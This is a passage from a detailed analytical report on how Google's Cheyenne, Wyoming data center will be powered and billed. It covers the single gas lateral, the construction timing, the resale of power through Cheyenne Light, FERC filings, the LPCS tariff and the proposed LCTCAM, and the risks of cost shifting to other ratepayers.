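Since a 2024 amendment, the LPCS tariff has also required customers to keep their own backup generation on site. Google's known plans include batteries but no generators. Either its contract treats the batteries or Tallgrass's turbines as sufficient, or Google will install generators that have drawn little attention. Black Hills might also be able to use such generators for other customers. Schlachter suggested that backup generators under the LPCS tariff could take part in a market program that calls on large customers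 to cut their demand in emergencies.

### One pipeline for the whole site

A single 7.2-mile branch line, or lateral, will supply gas to all the turbines and fuel cells at the Cheyenne Power Hub. The 36-inch-wide pipe connects the site to Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline, which runs 1,700 miles from western Colorado to the eastern United States. Tallgrass began building the $57.3 million lateral in March 2026.

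The lateral can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is a million Btu. At an average heat rate of 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, this much gas supports

419,000 ÷ 24 h ≈ 17,460 dekatherms an hour

17,460 ÷ 7 ≈ 2,490 MW,

or about 2.5 GW. That is less than the 2.7 GW portfolio but comfortably more than the load. The average of 7 million is on the high side for a normal day. If the large units ran at full output and the fuel cells supplied the other 640 MW, the campus would use about 288,000 dekatherms a day, or 69 percent of the lateral's capacity. With one large unit out of service and less efficient small turbines making up the difference, the figure would rise to 79 percent.

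The lateral would not carry enough gas to run every machine on the site at full output. The fleet that Tallgrass requested in July would burn about 460,000 dekatherms a day at full output, but the campus will never need that much power.

Dependence on a single gas line is a more serious problem than the line's size. A break in the lateral would stop all the turbines, including the spares, and the fuel cells. The batteries could keep the computers running long enough to shut down safely. After that, only the 590 MW grid service would remain, which is a third of the full load.

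Even this protection depends on where Black Hills builds its $1.8 billion plant, which is one of the most important missing facts about the project. The grid service will work as a backup if the plant is elsewhere in the region and has a separate gas supply. If Black Hills builds it next to the campus and connects it to the same lateral, a failure of that lateral would cut off fuel to it and the other plants together. The extra demand could also exceed the lateral's capacity on days when all the plants run near full output.

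### Getting the plants ready in time

The site needs the gas lateral and the utility's Robinson Substation before demand starts to rise in 2027, and both were under construction by the summer of 2026. In July, Tallgrass's crews were laying out pipe along the route and finishing the concrete work at the gas meter station. The Public Service Commission approved the roughly $20.5 million substation in May. It has ten connections for power lines, six of them for future use.

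The two large units will probably start well after the first computers do. Tallgrass expects its construction workforce to peak at 2,740 people in early 2028, which is when service to the campus was due to begin under Black Hills' June schedule. A construction workforce does not usually peak when a plant is nearly finished, so the units are more likely to start in 2029, about three years after the first deliveries. Tallgrass might, however, run the gas turbines alone before the steam equipment is ready.

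The fuel cells fall in between. AEP expects the plant to add to its earnings in 2027 and to be fully in service by December 2028, according to Ehsan. Earnings in 2027 would suggest that some cells will be running by then, which would fit the start of Google's ramp. Because the cabinets work independently, AEP can start using the first ones while it installs the rest.

A simple model shows how much delay the project could tolerate. Google plans four buildings, and 1.8 GW divided by four is 450 MW. Assume that the load grows steadily by that amount each year, from zero at the start of 2027 to 1.8 GW at the end of 2030. The capacity that the tariff requires would then grow as follows:

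| End of year | Load (MW) | Required capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 450 | 518 |
| 2028 | 900 | 1,035 |
| 2029 | 1,350 | 1,553 |
| 2030 | 1,800 | 2,070 |

Google has not published its actual schedule, and a real load rises in jumps as buildings open. The model also assumes that Tallgrass installs all the small turbines it requested in July, with 670 MW of capacity at the site, and keeps the temporary ones as long as needed.

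With the small turbines and the fuel cells, the campus would have 1,372 MW at the end of 2028. That would satisfy the tariff until about August 2029, after which the campus would also need at least one of the large units or grid service from Black Hills. If the full 590 MW of grid service were available, the large units could be delayed until October 2030 without slowing the ramp.

A delay to the fuel cells would cause trouble earlier, because the small turbines alone would be enough only until about April 2028. Adding the grid service would extend that to June 2029, but only if Black Hills had finished its own generation or found enough power to buy. If both the fuel cells and the Black Hills plant were late, Google would have to open its second building more slowly or pay for more temporary turbines.

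Delays would also raise fuel costs, even if Google's computers started running on schedule. Small turbines burn about 50% more gas than the large units for the same output. Running 500 MW of small turbines for a year in place of a large unit would take about 15 million extra dekatherms of gas, which would cost about $46 million at $3 per dekatherm.

AEP has the firmest deadline. It has said that the fuel cells must be in place and ready to operate by the end of 2028 to qualify for the federal investment tax credit, and its target for full service is December 2028. The credit is normally 30 percent of a project's qualifying costs, so it could be worth $1.2 billion if the whole $4 billion qualified. If the plant were a few months late, AEP might still get part of the credit for cabinets that were already working. But the deadline gives it a strong reason to finish the plant even if Google's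 buildings are running late.

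## How the electricity is sold to Google

Google will buy its electricity from the utility Cheyenne Light, although other companies own most of the plants. Tallgrass will sell the utility all the output of its turbines, AEP will sell it all the output of its fuel cells, and the utility will resell the power to Google. Tallgrass's subsidiary Cheyenne Power Hub described this arrangement to FERC in July 2026. According to measuredai, it applies in all three phases of the project, so the utility will also resell power from the temporary turbines that run the first computers.

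### From the plant to the server

Power plants raise the voltage of the electricity they send out so that the same power needs less current and loses less energy as heat in the wires. At the Cheyenne Power Hub, 230-kilovolt (kV) lines between 1,000 and 2,000 feet long run from the turbines and fuel cells to the CPH Substation, a large yard on the northern edge of Tallgrass's site. Cheyenne Light takes ownership of the power at the substation.

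Transformers in the yard lower the voltage to 34.5 kV, and the 20 or so dedicated lines take the power to the campus. At full load each line would carry about 90 MW, so a fault on one would cut Google's supply by only about 5 percent. Google's equipment then lowers the voltage further, to a few hundred volts for the machines.

The sale to Google also takes place in Tallgrass's yard, so Cheyenne Light owns each megawatt-hour very briefly, and most of the power never enters its transmission network. For this part of the supply, the utility is mainly a middleman. It buys from several generators, matches their output to the load and bills Google.

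### The link to the wider grid

The 590 MW of grid service reaches the campus by another route, across the utility's transmission network to the Robinson Substation, which Cheyenne Light is building half a mile north of Tallgrass's yard. Two of the utility's 230 kV lines connect it to the yard. Robinson is a switching station, which joins lines but has no transformers to lower the voltage, so Tallgrass's yard lowers the voltage of the grid power as well.

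Cheyenne Light will own Robinson, but Google is paying the cost of about $20.5 million, which is just over 0.1 percent of its $17 billion investment. Four line connections will be in use at first, presumably two to Tallgrass's yard and two to the existing network. The six spare connections leave room for a larger campus, new plants or other customers, who would then benefit from a station that Google had paid for.

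Up to 600 MW can also flow out through Robinson, from Tallgrass's site to the rest of the grid. This limit matters when the campus needs less power than the plants can produce. For example, if the campus is drawing 900 MW and all 2,100 MW of contracted plants are available, they could produce another 1,200 MW, but only 600 MW of that could leave the site. The limit does not affect how much the utility can buy from the generators or deliver to Google.

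If Google left, the same plants could sell at most 600 MW, or 29 percent of their capacity, unless someone enlarged the link and probably the lines beyond it. Cheyenne Light's other customers could not use that much. The plants' owners therefore depend on this one campus to buy about 1.5 GW, regardless of power prices elsewhere in the West.

### Why this is not behind-the-meter supply

A utility's meter records the electricity a customer takes from the utility, so a customer with a generator on its own side of the meter, or "behind the meter", buys less. A campus that used 1,800 MWh in an hour and generated 1,700 MWh behind the meter would buy only 100 MWh. At Cheyenne, the meter would record all 1,800 MWh, because the utility owns the power before Google does. Only Google's batteries will be behind the meter.

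The air permit application nevertheless described the power hub as "a behind-the-meter power generation facility". At the county hearing in January 2026, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, Matt Field, called the plan "BYOP, bring your own power". Baxtel, which publishes data center news and listings, reported that Tallgrass was still using similar language after Google took over.

The air regulator had no reason to object to the description, because it regulates the plants' emissions, and the plants do stand next to the data center and send power straight to it. FERC regulates sales, so Tallgrass had to be more exact about who buys what. Google's August petition to the Public Service Commission matched the FERC filing, stating that Google would "purchase electricity from the Company", meaning Cheyenne Light. The October agreements then made the utility the supplier.

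"Bring your own power" loosely describes the arrangement. The new plants would not be built without the campus, and Google is not asking for power from Cheyenne's existing plants. But Google will not own the new plants, and it cannot run them for itself without the utility.

The electricity is sold through the utility, probably for legal reasons. A direct sale from Tallgrass to Google would be a retail sale in Cheyenne Light's service territory, and selling to the utility avoids this because that sale is wholesale. Google could perhaps have kept the supply behind the meter by owning the plants itself. Wes Ashton, a Black Hills vice president, told Cowboy State Daily that contracts with large customers can include behind-the-meter generation. Once Google had decided to leave ownership of the plants to Tallgrass and AEP, selling through the utility was the obvious choice.

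### What Google gains and gives up

The Cheyenne data center will have its own power plants and a grid connection from the start, an arrangement Google seems to want. In November 2025, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said the company preferred to connect data centers to the grid. She said it would consider building power plants beside them where the rules allowed, but wanted a path to connect those sites to the grid too.

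The main practical advantage is reliability, because Google can draw on Cheyenne Light's network when a plant at the site fails. One supplier also coordinates the turbines and fuel cells, which have different owners and running costs. The utility can sell some of the campus's spare power to others and, if the contract provides for it, credit Google with the proceeds.

In exchange, Google pays Cheyenne Light to act as a middleman. The charge is confidential, but a rate of $1 per MWh would come to about $12.6 million a year with the campus at 80 percent of full load. Google also gives up the usual saving from behind-the-meter generation, which avoids network charges on power that never crosses the network. How much Google will pay toward the wider grid depends on its contract and on the LCTCAM, a transmission charge that Cheyenne Light proposed in June.

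Google also has less control. Black Hills manages the contracted plants, and the Public Service Commission oversees the tariff under which Google buys. A future commission could change the tariff in ways Google dislikes, though a long contract should shield most of the price from such changes. For a company with Google's money, avoiding the work of running an electric utility in Wyoming is probably worth a modest fee and some regulation.

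### A tariff first written for Microsoft

Cheyenne Light will serve Google under its Large Power Contract Service tariff, which grew out of a request made in 2011. The utility had only about 41,000 customers when a prospective customer, evidently Microsoft, asked it to propose a way to supply a large data center. The utility filed the tariff in October 2015. Microsoft joined the case and told the Public Service Commission that approval was "essential" to its plans in Cheyenne.

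The commission approved the tariff in July 2016, calling it "the beginning of a controlled experiment" and noting that the new load could nearly double the utility's existing load. Google is buying power under this tariff, which Black Hills Energy says it developed with an early data center customer, one of Google's main competitors.

Ordinary rates reflect the average cost of the utility's plants, old and new, but LPCS customers get no share of those plants. Cheyenne Light assigns costs to each of them based on what it spends to serve that customer. Google therefore gets no cheap power from plants that Cheyenne's households have largely paid off, and it does not have to contribute to old plants that have become expensive to run.

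Ashton told Cowboy State Daily that the utility first studies the generation and transmission a new load would require. It then negotiates several agreements with the customer and files a plan with state regulators, who examine whether it protects existing customers. The process takes months and sometimes years. Black Hills already serves about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers, and in June it was talking to about a dozen more companies.

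Each LPCS customer also needs its own capacity, at the 115 percent ratio already described. One permitted source is a generator that "the Company" owns and has built for a single customer. Measuredai puts Tallgrass's turbines in this category, but "the Company" means Cheyenne Light, so the wording better fits Black Hills' own $1.8 billion of generation. The turbines would instead qualify as purchased capacity.

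The utility's 2026 resource plan leaves these customers' capacity to their own contracts. It forecasts that the customers already under contract will reach a combined peak of 650 MW between 2031 and 2033. The forecast excludes Google, which had not yet signed. Adding Google's campus would bring the total to about 2,450 MW, nearly four times the forecast. The plan therefore omits most of the generation Cheyenne was about to get.

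The exact start date of Google's contract is uncertain. Baxtel's *Google*, a directory entry for the first building, gives September 2026 but cites no source. The date is plausible because Black Hills had hoped to reach final agreements by the end of the third quarter. The company could have signed in September and announced the deal on 6 October.

### Three ways to supply a large customer

*Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (Schlachter, 2026) describes a mix of market energy, contracted plants and utility-owned plants. The mix varies from one campus to the next and determines who owns the plants and how much Black Hills has to invest.

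| | Market energy | Contracted plants | Utility-owned plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plants | Various sellers | An outside company | Black Hills |
| What the customer pays | Market cost and a management fee | Contract cost and any agreed fee | Cost of the plant and a return, through rates specific to the customer |
| Black Hills' investment | Small | Small | Large |
| Main use so far | Microsoft and Meta | Google, about 2.1 GW | Google, $1.8 billion |

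With market energy, the customer takes the price risk. If power costs $40 per MWh in one hour and $400 in the next, the customer pays both prices. The utility collects its fee and needs little capital, a model Black Hills Energy has called "capital-light." It worked for Microsoft and Meta because their loads were small enough for the regional market to supply. An extra 1.8 GW around the clock would be harder to supply, particularly on evenings when every utility in the region is short of power.

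Black Hills has contracts for power from Tallgrass's turbines and AEP's fuel cells, which make up nearly four-fifths of the 2.7 GW portfolio, so it does not have to pay to build those plants. If a plant costs more than planned, its owner should normally bear the loss, unless the contract allows it to raise the price. The owner also keeps most of the profit.

Generation that Black Hills owns works like a traditional utility investment, except that one customer pays for it instead of everyone in Cheyenne. Cost overruns are handled under the contract and by regulators. Google appears to be the first customer for which the company will use this model on a large scale.

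The mix of power sources was still open in August, when Evans would not tell investors how many megawatts Black Hills itself would serve. Measuredai expected the final agreements to settle whether the campus would use contracted plants or utility-owned ones, and the agreements include both. Market energy may also supply grid service before Black Hills finishes its own plants, and later whenever it is cheaper than running them.

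The combination gets Google its power sooner than a single owner of everything could have, because Tallgrass and AEP had already ordered their machines. It also lets Black Hills make a large investment of its own without having to finance a portfolio that would cost several times as much.

### AEP's contract with Google

AEP agreed to sell the fuel cells' output long before the utility had a final deal. In 2024 AEP ordered 100 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, with an option on another 900 MW. Reuters reported in January 2026 that AEP had used a substantial part of the option and had signed a 20-year contract to sell the entire output of a planned plant near Cheyenne to an unnamed customer, which was Google.

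The contract is take-or-pay, according to Ehsan, so Google pays whether or not it uses the power. A simple calculation shows why AEP would want such a term. If it had to recover its $4 billion in equal parts over 20 years, it would need $200 million a year. Running without a break, the plant would produce

702 MW × 8,760 h ≈ 6.15 million MWh a year,

and the $200 million would come to about $33 per MWh. If the campus took only half the power and AEP could charge only for what it used, it would need $65 per MWh. This leaves out fuel, maintenance, replacement cells, financing costs and profit, as well as the tax credit, which would lower the figures. With take-or-pay, AEP does not have to worry about how busy Google's computers are.

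AEP cannot sell the same megawatt-hour to both Google and Cheyenne Light, so it probably sells the electricity to Cheyenne Light and uses its contract with Google to fix what it earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the contract promises AEP $90 per MWh and Cheyenne Light pays it $40. Google would pay AEP the remaining $50. Google would also buy the power from Cheyenne Light for $40 plus a fee, bringing its total cost to $90 plus the fee.

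Another possibility is that Cheyenne Light pays AEP the full price and passes it on to Google, whose contract with AEP serves as a guarantee. The companies have not published the details. Either way, AEP can collect from Google if the campus uses less power than expected, so Cheyenne Light does not carry that risk for the fuel cells. It is unclear whether Google has given Tallgrass a similar guarantee for its turbines, which supply twice as much of the contracted capacity as the fuel cells.

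The dates suggest that the companies planned the contracts together. If AEP meets its December 2028 target for full service, its 20-year term will end in December 2048. Black Hills' agreements with Google also run through 2048.

In January, AEP's contract still depended on several conditions, which the company expected to meet by midyear. In June, the month Crusoe left, the two sides extended the deadline and kept a decision point in December 2026. They had also agreed that if the Cheyenne project did not go ahead, Google could send the fuel cells to another site, which AEP's chief financial officer said "could be anywhere in the U.S." AEP could also make Google take over the equipment at cost plus about 10 percent, or roughly $2.9 billion for the $2.65 billion purchase.

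Google had therefore accepted a large financial risk while still telling Wyoming regulators that it was only "considering" the project. It could limit that risk by moving the fuel cells to another of its data centers that needs power, since fuel cells are much easier to move than a large combined-cycle plant.

The option to relocate the fuel cells probably matters little now that both companies have publicly tied them to Cheyenne. Neither company has made clear whether the option has formally ended or lasts until the December decision. Moving the fuel cells would leave the campus 702 MW short, probably before the large turbines are ready.

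### What Tallgrass asked of FERC

Tallgrass and AEP sell the power to Google through a utility, Cheyenne Light, so their sales to the utility are wholesale and FERC regulates them. If Google had owned the plants and used all their power itself, there would have been no wholesale sale to regulate.

Cheyenne Power Hub asked FERC in July 2026 for a waiver covering the CPH Substation and the lines that lead to it. It most likely sought relief from FERC's open-access rules, which require companies that own transmission lines to carry power for others on equal terms, so that they can't use the lines to shut out competing generators. An owner must publish a tariff for the service, run a website where customers can reserve capacity on the lines, and keep its transmission staff separate from the people who sell its power.

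Tallgrass may count as a transmission company, though it would not normally consider itself one, because its yard will carry AEP's power as well as its own. FERC has long waived its rules for transmission companies for what it calls "limited and discrete" facilities, such as a private line from a wind farm to the grid, usually until another company asks to use them. The short lines and single customer at Cheyenne favor a waiver, but the size of the yard, the separate owners of the plants and the two-way link to the grid make the case less ordinary.

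Cheyenne Power Hub asked FERC to decide by 1 September 2026 so that it could start raising money for the project that month. It is unclear whether FERC ruled by then, or what it decided. The October agreements kept Tallgrass's plants in the portfolio, which suggests that the matter had not become a serious obstacle but does not prove that FERC granted the waiver. A refusal would not have prohibited the sales, but Tallgrass would have had to write a transmission tariff and follow the other rules, at some cost and perhaps with a delay to its financing.

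The filing may also need an update, since its figures for the fuel cells and turbines were not final.

Tallgrass needs separate permission, called market-based rate authority, to sell wholesale power at negotiated prices. FERC grants it to sellers that don't control enough of the supply to push up prices. In July, Cheyenne Power Hub promised to apply "shortly". It seems well placed to qualify because it will have sold its whole output to Cheyenne Light under contract, leaving little it could use to influence the market. FERC normally acts on these applications within 60 days, but Tallgrass needs a decision before the first turbines start selling power, which could be as early as 2027.

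## Who pays, and whether other customers are protected

Black Hills has repeatedly promised that data centers will not raise other customers' bills. In a flyer for Cheyenne residents, the company wrote that large customers "pay their own way", and Wes Ashton, its vice president, said that "the cost-causer is the cost-payer." Jean (2026) reported in *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge Of Power-Hungry Wyoming Data* that Wyoming regulators, consumer advocates and legislators have often praised the company's large-load tariff.

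The promise concerns cost shifting, in which one group of customers pays costs that another group causes. A campus the size of Google's could shift costs in four main ways: it competes with other customers for gas and electricity, it may need their reserves when its own plants fail, it shares transmission lines with them, and it could leave behind plants that nobody else needs. The protections against this are the LPCS tariff, the proposed LCTCAM and Google's confidential contract.

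### Fuel and power prices

Cheyenne Light's ordinary customers pay for fuel and purchased power through a power cost adjustment, a charge that rises and falls with those costs. Black Hills Energy's tariff, *Large Power Contract Service* (2024), excludes large customers from this adjustment, so high power costs for the data center do not raise a household's charge.

The tariff also gives ordinary customers the cheapest power when the utility buys for both groups at once. Suppose Cheyenne Light buys 100 MWh at $30 per MWh and 400 MWh at $60 for the same hour, and ordinary customers need 100 MWh. They get the $30 power and pay $3,000, instead of the $5,400 they would pay at the average price of $54.

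This rule covers only similar purchases made at the same time for the same delivery period, and it does not address Google's effect on market prices. If Cheyenne Light had to find several hundred extra megawatts on a hot evening, even the cheapest offer might cost more than usual. Google's demand could also raise gas prices, though probably only slightly. On a normal day at full load, the campus would burn about 288,000 dekatherms, roughly a quarter of one percent of American gas production. Because the Rockies Express Pipeline connects the area to a national market, heating bills in Cheyenne should hardly change.

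### Reserves and overhead

If Google fell short of the tariff's 115 percent capacity requirement, Cheyenne Light could buy the missing capacity at Google's expense or reduce Google's service. Large customers also pay under the tariff for ancillary services, which include the fast-acting reserves that keep a grid stable. On paper, other customers pay for neither the missing capacity nor these services.

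The risk of an outage is harder to assign than the costs. If one of Tallgrass's large units failed, the campus would suddenly lose more power than Cheyenne Light's record peak demand. Either the utility's network would have to carry replacement power, or Google would have to cut its demand almost as quickly. An operator's mistake could leave part of Cheyenne without power, and billing Google correctly would not help the people affected.

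The separation between Google and ordinary customers is also not quite complete. The LPCS tariff is open only to customers who also take ordinary industrial service, which has a 13 MW minimum. Google will therefore presumably buy at least that much at ordinary rates, from the plants that serve everyone else. This is less than 1 percent of its load but 6 percent of 215 MW, the peak demand from ordinary customers that the utility used when it last set base rates. Google will help pay for those plants, but it will also use some of their capacity, and all customers may have to pay to replace it.

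Other customers could gain if Google shares overhead costs, such as offices and accounting. In the tariff's example, large customers pay $3.68 a month toward overhead for each kilowatt of peak demand. At 1.8 GW, that would be $79 million a year, more than 25 times the overhead in the example, so Google's actual rate is surely much lower. Even a small payment would reduce what others have to cover. LPCS customers also pay the utility's surcharge for complying with Wyoming's carbon capture law, but they are exempt from the surcharge that funds energy-saving programs.

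### Sharing the transmission network

Households in Cheyenne pay for transmission through a separate charge on their bills. In November 2025 Cheyenne Light applied for a residential rate of 3.575 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the Wyoming Public Service Commission's *Public notices* (2025). A home using 875 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $31, or $375 a year.

That charge weakens an argument the company often makes. A Black Hills representative told a Cheyenne forum that the utility had requested only one rate increase in a decade, despite the data centers. As Jean pointed out, this counts only base-rate cases, the full reviews in which the commission resets a utility's general prices. Customers pay for fuel, power and most of the Ready Wyoming transmission project through other charges. Ashton said that rates "have held steady as a result" of data center growth but had no figure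 for the effect.

On 19 June 2026 Cheyenne Light proposed the Large Customer Transmission Cost Adjustment Mechanism, or LCTCAM. According to measuredai, it would apply to LPCS customers and to others with dedicated transmission facilities of 25 MW or more. They would pay the full cost of new transmission built for them, plus a share of the common system's cost in proportion to their load.

The LPCS tariff already assigns transmission costs in both of these ways. The proposal would mainly make it harder for a customer to stop paying. Each customer would give a binding ten-year demand forecast, which it could later raise but not lower. It would also have to provide collateral and pay a fee if it left early. Cheyenne Light could earn a return on new lines while building them, so large customers would start paying before the lines went into use.

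### A load-ratio example

A load-ratio share is a customer's load divided by the total load on the system:

share = customer's load ÷ (customer's load + everyone else's load).

Suppose the common transmission system costs $60 million a year and everyone except Google has a combined load of 439 MW, the record peak. Google's share of that cost depends on how much of its load the utility counts.

| Load counted for Google | MW | Google's share | Google pays | Others pay |
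|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 1,800 | 80% | $48 million | $12 million |
| Grid service | 590 | 57% | $34 million | $26 million |
| Modest use at the peak hour | 100 | 19% | $11 million | $49 million |

The choice between these rows is worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Google could argue for a low figure because most of its power will travel from Tallgrass's yard to the campus without entering the utility's network. But Google will rely on that network whenever a large turbine fails, which is a good reason to count at least the 590 MW. It is unclear which measure the utility will use. Schlachter gave a lower peak of around 300 MW in July, which would make Google's three shares 86, 66 and 25 percent.

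In all three cases, other customers pay less than the $60 million they would owe without Google. But the campus may make the common system more expensive. If it added $20 million a year to the cost, other customers would still save money if the utility counted more than about 146 MW of Google's load, and would pay more than before if it counted less. What they pay therefore depends heavily on whether regulators treat a new line as built for Google, which would then pay for all of it, or as part of the common system.

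The binding forecast matters when a customer needs less power than it forecast. If Google forecast 590 MW but later needed only 300 MW, paying for actual use would reduce its share to 41 percent and shift about $10 million a year to other customers. With a binding forecast, it would keep paying $34 million. A ten-year forecast made in 2027 would end in 2037, but the power agreements run through 2048, so Google would have to keep renewing the forecast for the protection to last.

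The exit fee would have to cover a larger loss. In the example with $80 million of common costs, other customers would pay $34 million while Google remained a customer and $80 million after it left. If nobody else took over Google's share, a fee that covered only a year or two of the difference would not protect the other customers for long.

A federal rule protects another group, the wholesale customers who use Cheyenne Light's transmission lines. Since 2025, the formula for their rates has excluded equipment that the utility assigns directly to large retail customers. Measuredai found that the excluded equipment rose from zero to $78.8 million in the first year. The utility's worksheet did not name the retail customers, but the total cannot include Google's substation because its construction did not start until June 2026.

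### The case before the Public Service Commission

Cheyenne Light asked the commission to approve the LCTCAM by 1 September 2026 so the charge could take effect on 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled or required changes. The utility presented the charge as consistent with Governor Mark Gordon's executive order on data centers, "Data Centers the Wyoming Way", which suggests it expected political support.

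The main parties had joined the case by August, but none had yet taken a position on the merits. Microsoft told the commission that it already owned and operated data centers in Cheyenne and that the case would affect its transmission costs. A line built mainly for Google might also serve Microsoft, so Microsoft has a stake in how the utility divides costs among large customers. Google joined the case as a prospective customer.

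Two industrial customers, the explosives maker Dyno Nobel and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, brought in consultants. Both companies had taken part in the 2016 case over the original LPCS tariff. They may worry about paying to expand the grid for data centers, or about being subject to the new charge themselves. The state's consumer advocate was still reviewing the proposal.

Google would still have had to pay to use the network after a rejection, because the LPCS tariff would have applied. The binding forecasts, exit fees and collateral would have had to come from private contracts. Google may have accepted similar terms in October, but households would have had no way to check them.

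### If Google leaves early

The LPCS tariff lets a customer end its service with ten days' notice, as long as it meets its contractual obligations. Nearly all the protection against an early exit therefore depends on the contract. Jean noted that no large customer in Cheyenne has ever left or scaled back.

Black Hills also manages the risk through deposits, service agreements and facilities agreements, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Wrestles With Unprecedented Power Demand From Massive Data Centers* (2026). The tariff allows the utility to demand a deposit, a guarantee or a letter of credit, but does not require it to. A guarantee from Google's parent would be especially valuable because Google is developing the campus through a subsidiary. If only the subsidiary signed the power contract, Black Hills might be unable to claim against the rest of the company. Given how much money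 is at stake, Black Hills very likely asked for more than the subsidiary's signature.

The LCTCAM's exit fee would not solve this problem, because it covers transmission and not power plants. Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on gas-fired generation, and part of that could go unpaid. If the plant starts at the beginning of 2029 and Google pays off its cost in equal yearly amounts, the unpaid balance depends on how many years the utility spreads the cost over.

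| End of year | Balance with a 35-year life | Balance with a 20-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | $1,491 million | $1,260 million |
| 2038 | $1,286 million | $900 million |
| 2048 | $771 million | $0 |

Gas plants often run for 30 years or more, and an example in the LPCS tariff, for a different charge, implies a life of 35 years. Spreading the plant's cost over 20 years would match the contract much better. Google would pay $90 million a year toward that cost instead of $51 million, but nothing would remain unpaid when the agreements ended. The public terms do not include the period the two companies chose.

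Cheyenne Light would need the commission's approval to add an unpaid balance to household bills, and the LPCS tariff's cost rules are an obstacle. The sums would also be unreasonably large for such a small utility. Even the $771 million left in 2048 would come to about $19,000 for each of the 41,000 customers Cheyenne Light had when Microsoft's tariff was under discussion.

A more realistic risk is that the utility would ask to use part of the plant for ordinary customers, perhaps to replace an older unit. This could be a fair deal if those customers needed the capacity and could not get it for less elsewhere. But if the plant can supply all 590 MW of grid service, its capacity is nearly three times their 215 MW peak. They could use only a small part of it, and the commission would have to make sure they did not pay for the rest.

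The Tallgrass contract could leave Cheyenne Light with an even larger bill. Tallgrass's turbines make up about 1,400 MW of the contracted resources. If Cheyenne Light agreed to pay $15 per kilowatt each month (an assumed price), it would owe about $250 million a year, even if Google left. The fuel cells carry less risk because Google has a take-or-pay contract with AEP. Cheyenne Light could protect itself by making Google responsible for the Tallgrass payments, or by agreeing with Tallgrass that the payments end if Google leaves.

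The tariff's "ring fencing" of large customers would only partly protect other customers. It keeps large customers' costs separate when the utility calculates rates, but does not put them in a separate company. Cheyenne Light, which runs the city's power lines, would itself owe Tallgrass the money. Shareholders should take the first loss. But if the loss damaged the utility's credit, lenders would charge it higher interest, which it could ask the commission to include in everyone's rates.

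### After 2048

The agreements will probably end long before the turbines wear out. If Google has paid off the Black Hills plant by then, the utility could offer Google a new contract, sell the power elsewhere or use some of the capacity for its other customers. Those customers might get cheap power from an old plant, but they would also take on the cost of its repairs and eventual demolition. Tallgrass and AEP would have to find their own buyers for the other plants' power, despite the limited connection to the wider grid.

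Google could also ask to move its load to an ordinary industrial rate. The LPCS tariff requires four years' notice so that the utility can work out what new capacity it needs. If all 1.8 GW moved, Google would account for almost nine-tenths of the load on ordinary rates, and the average cost that everyone pays would mostly reflect the cost of serving Google. Four years is enough time to plan for this, but the notice does not by itself keep other customers' bills down. The contract may rule out the move, and a future commission could also refuse to allow it on those terms.

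### Google's pledge to pay for all its power

Google has promised to structure its energy deals to "cover 100% of the costs of the power we use". The publicly known terms in Cheyenne support this pledge, and few electric utility customers accept terms like them. Google is paying for the Robinson Substation, has advanced cash for generating equipment, and has accepted a take-or-pay contract for the fuel cells.

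These facts do not prove that Google will cover 100 percent of the costs. The key contract terms are confidential, and whether it does also depends on which costs count. For example, if Google's demand raised the market price of electricity by 2 percent, Google would pay the higher price for its own power, but other customers would also pay more for theirs, even though Google had kept its pledge in the ordinary sense.

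The commission can check more than the public can because the LPCS tariff requires Cheyenne Light to file each customer's agreement confidentially before it sends the first bill. This is much better than no filing, but households must trust regulators to notice a weak exit clause.

The residential transmission charge and the next base-rate case will provide some public evidence of whether other customers are protected, though not much until Google is drawing a large amount of power. The charge should fall if Google pays a substantial share of the common transmission system's costs, unless the utility builds expensive new lines. The rate case will show whether Cheyenne Light wants ordinary customers to pay for any plant or staff it added for Google.

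Google made a similar commitment in Minnesota in February 2026, when it agreed to cover the utility Xcel Energy's cost of serving a data center in Pine Island, including new grid equipment. The new supply consists of 1,400 MW of wind power, 200 MW of solar power and a 300 MW battery system that can run for 100 hours, so the arrangement adds less to the demand for gas than the one in Cheyenne.

Xcel also has more than a million electricity customers in Minnesota. If Google left, those customers could probably use much of the new supply, and a mistake in dividing the costs would add little to each bill, though it might also be harder to notice. Cheyenne Light's other customers could not take on most of Google's plants at a reasonable price, so they need stronger exit terms than Xcel's customers do.

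### Rate increases elsewhere

Black Hills utilities sought higher rates in several places in 2026 while the company was negotiating with Google, so people may naturally suspect a connection.

| Area | Increase | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast Wyoming | 32%, or about $32 a month for an average home | Requested by August |
| South Dakota | About $16 a month for a typical home | Approved on 4 November |
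| Colorado | 8.8% | Under review in early December |

Black Hills Energy has asked to raise electric rates 32% in northeast Wyoming (Bleizeffer, 2026). South Dakota's commission unanimously approved a rate increase of $16 a month, and a further surcharge of about $20 a month may follow (Haiar, 2026). In Colorado, Pueblo residents objected to a proposed 8.8% rate increase at a public hearing (Skornik-Hayes, 2026).

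There is no clear evidence linking any of these increases to data centers, and the company's structure makes a direct link unlikely. Its utilities share a trade name but are separate companies with separate rates. Google, Microsoft and Meta are customers of Cheyenne Light, while Black Hills Power serves South Dakota and northeast Wyoming, and another subsidiary serves Colorado.

The timing also counts against a link to Google. Black Hills Power applied for the South Dakota increase on 19 February 2026, two months before Cheyenne Light and Google signed even their temporary equipment agreement, according to the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *Weekly Filings* (2026). A likelier source of new costs is Lange II, Black Hills Power's new plant in Rapid City. South Dakota law lets utilities start charging for new power plants outside a general rate case, which might explain the extra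 surcharge.

Customers in Rapid City could still pay indirectly for growth in Cheyenne, because their utility, Black Hills Power, shares a parent and a central services company with the Cheyenne utility. This could happen if the parent assigned too much of its overhead to Black Hills Power, or if borrowing for Google's plants raised interest costs across the group. Regulators in each state can look for such costs when they review rates.

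The increases give some support to Ashton's argument that data centers have helped Cheyenne. The city's utility has grown quickly and rarely asked for higher base rates, while a sister company without that growth, also in Wyoming, is seeking a 32 percent increase. But the two utilities have different plants and customers, and the comparison leaves out Cheyenne's transmission charge.

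## What Black Hills stands to earn and lose

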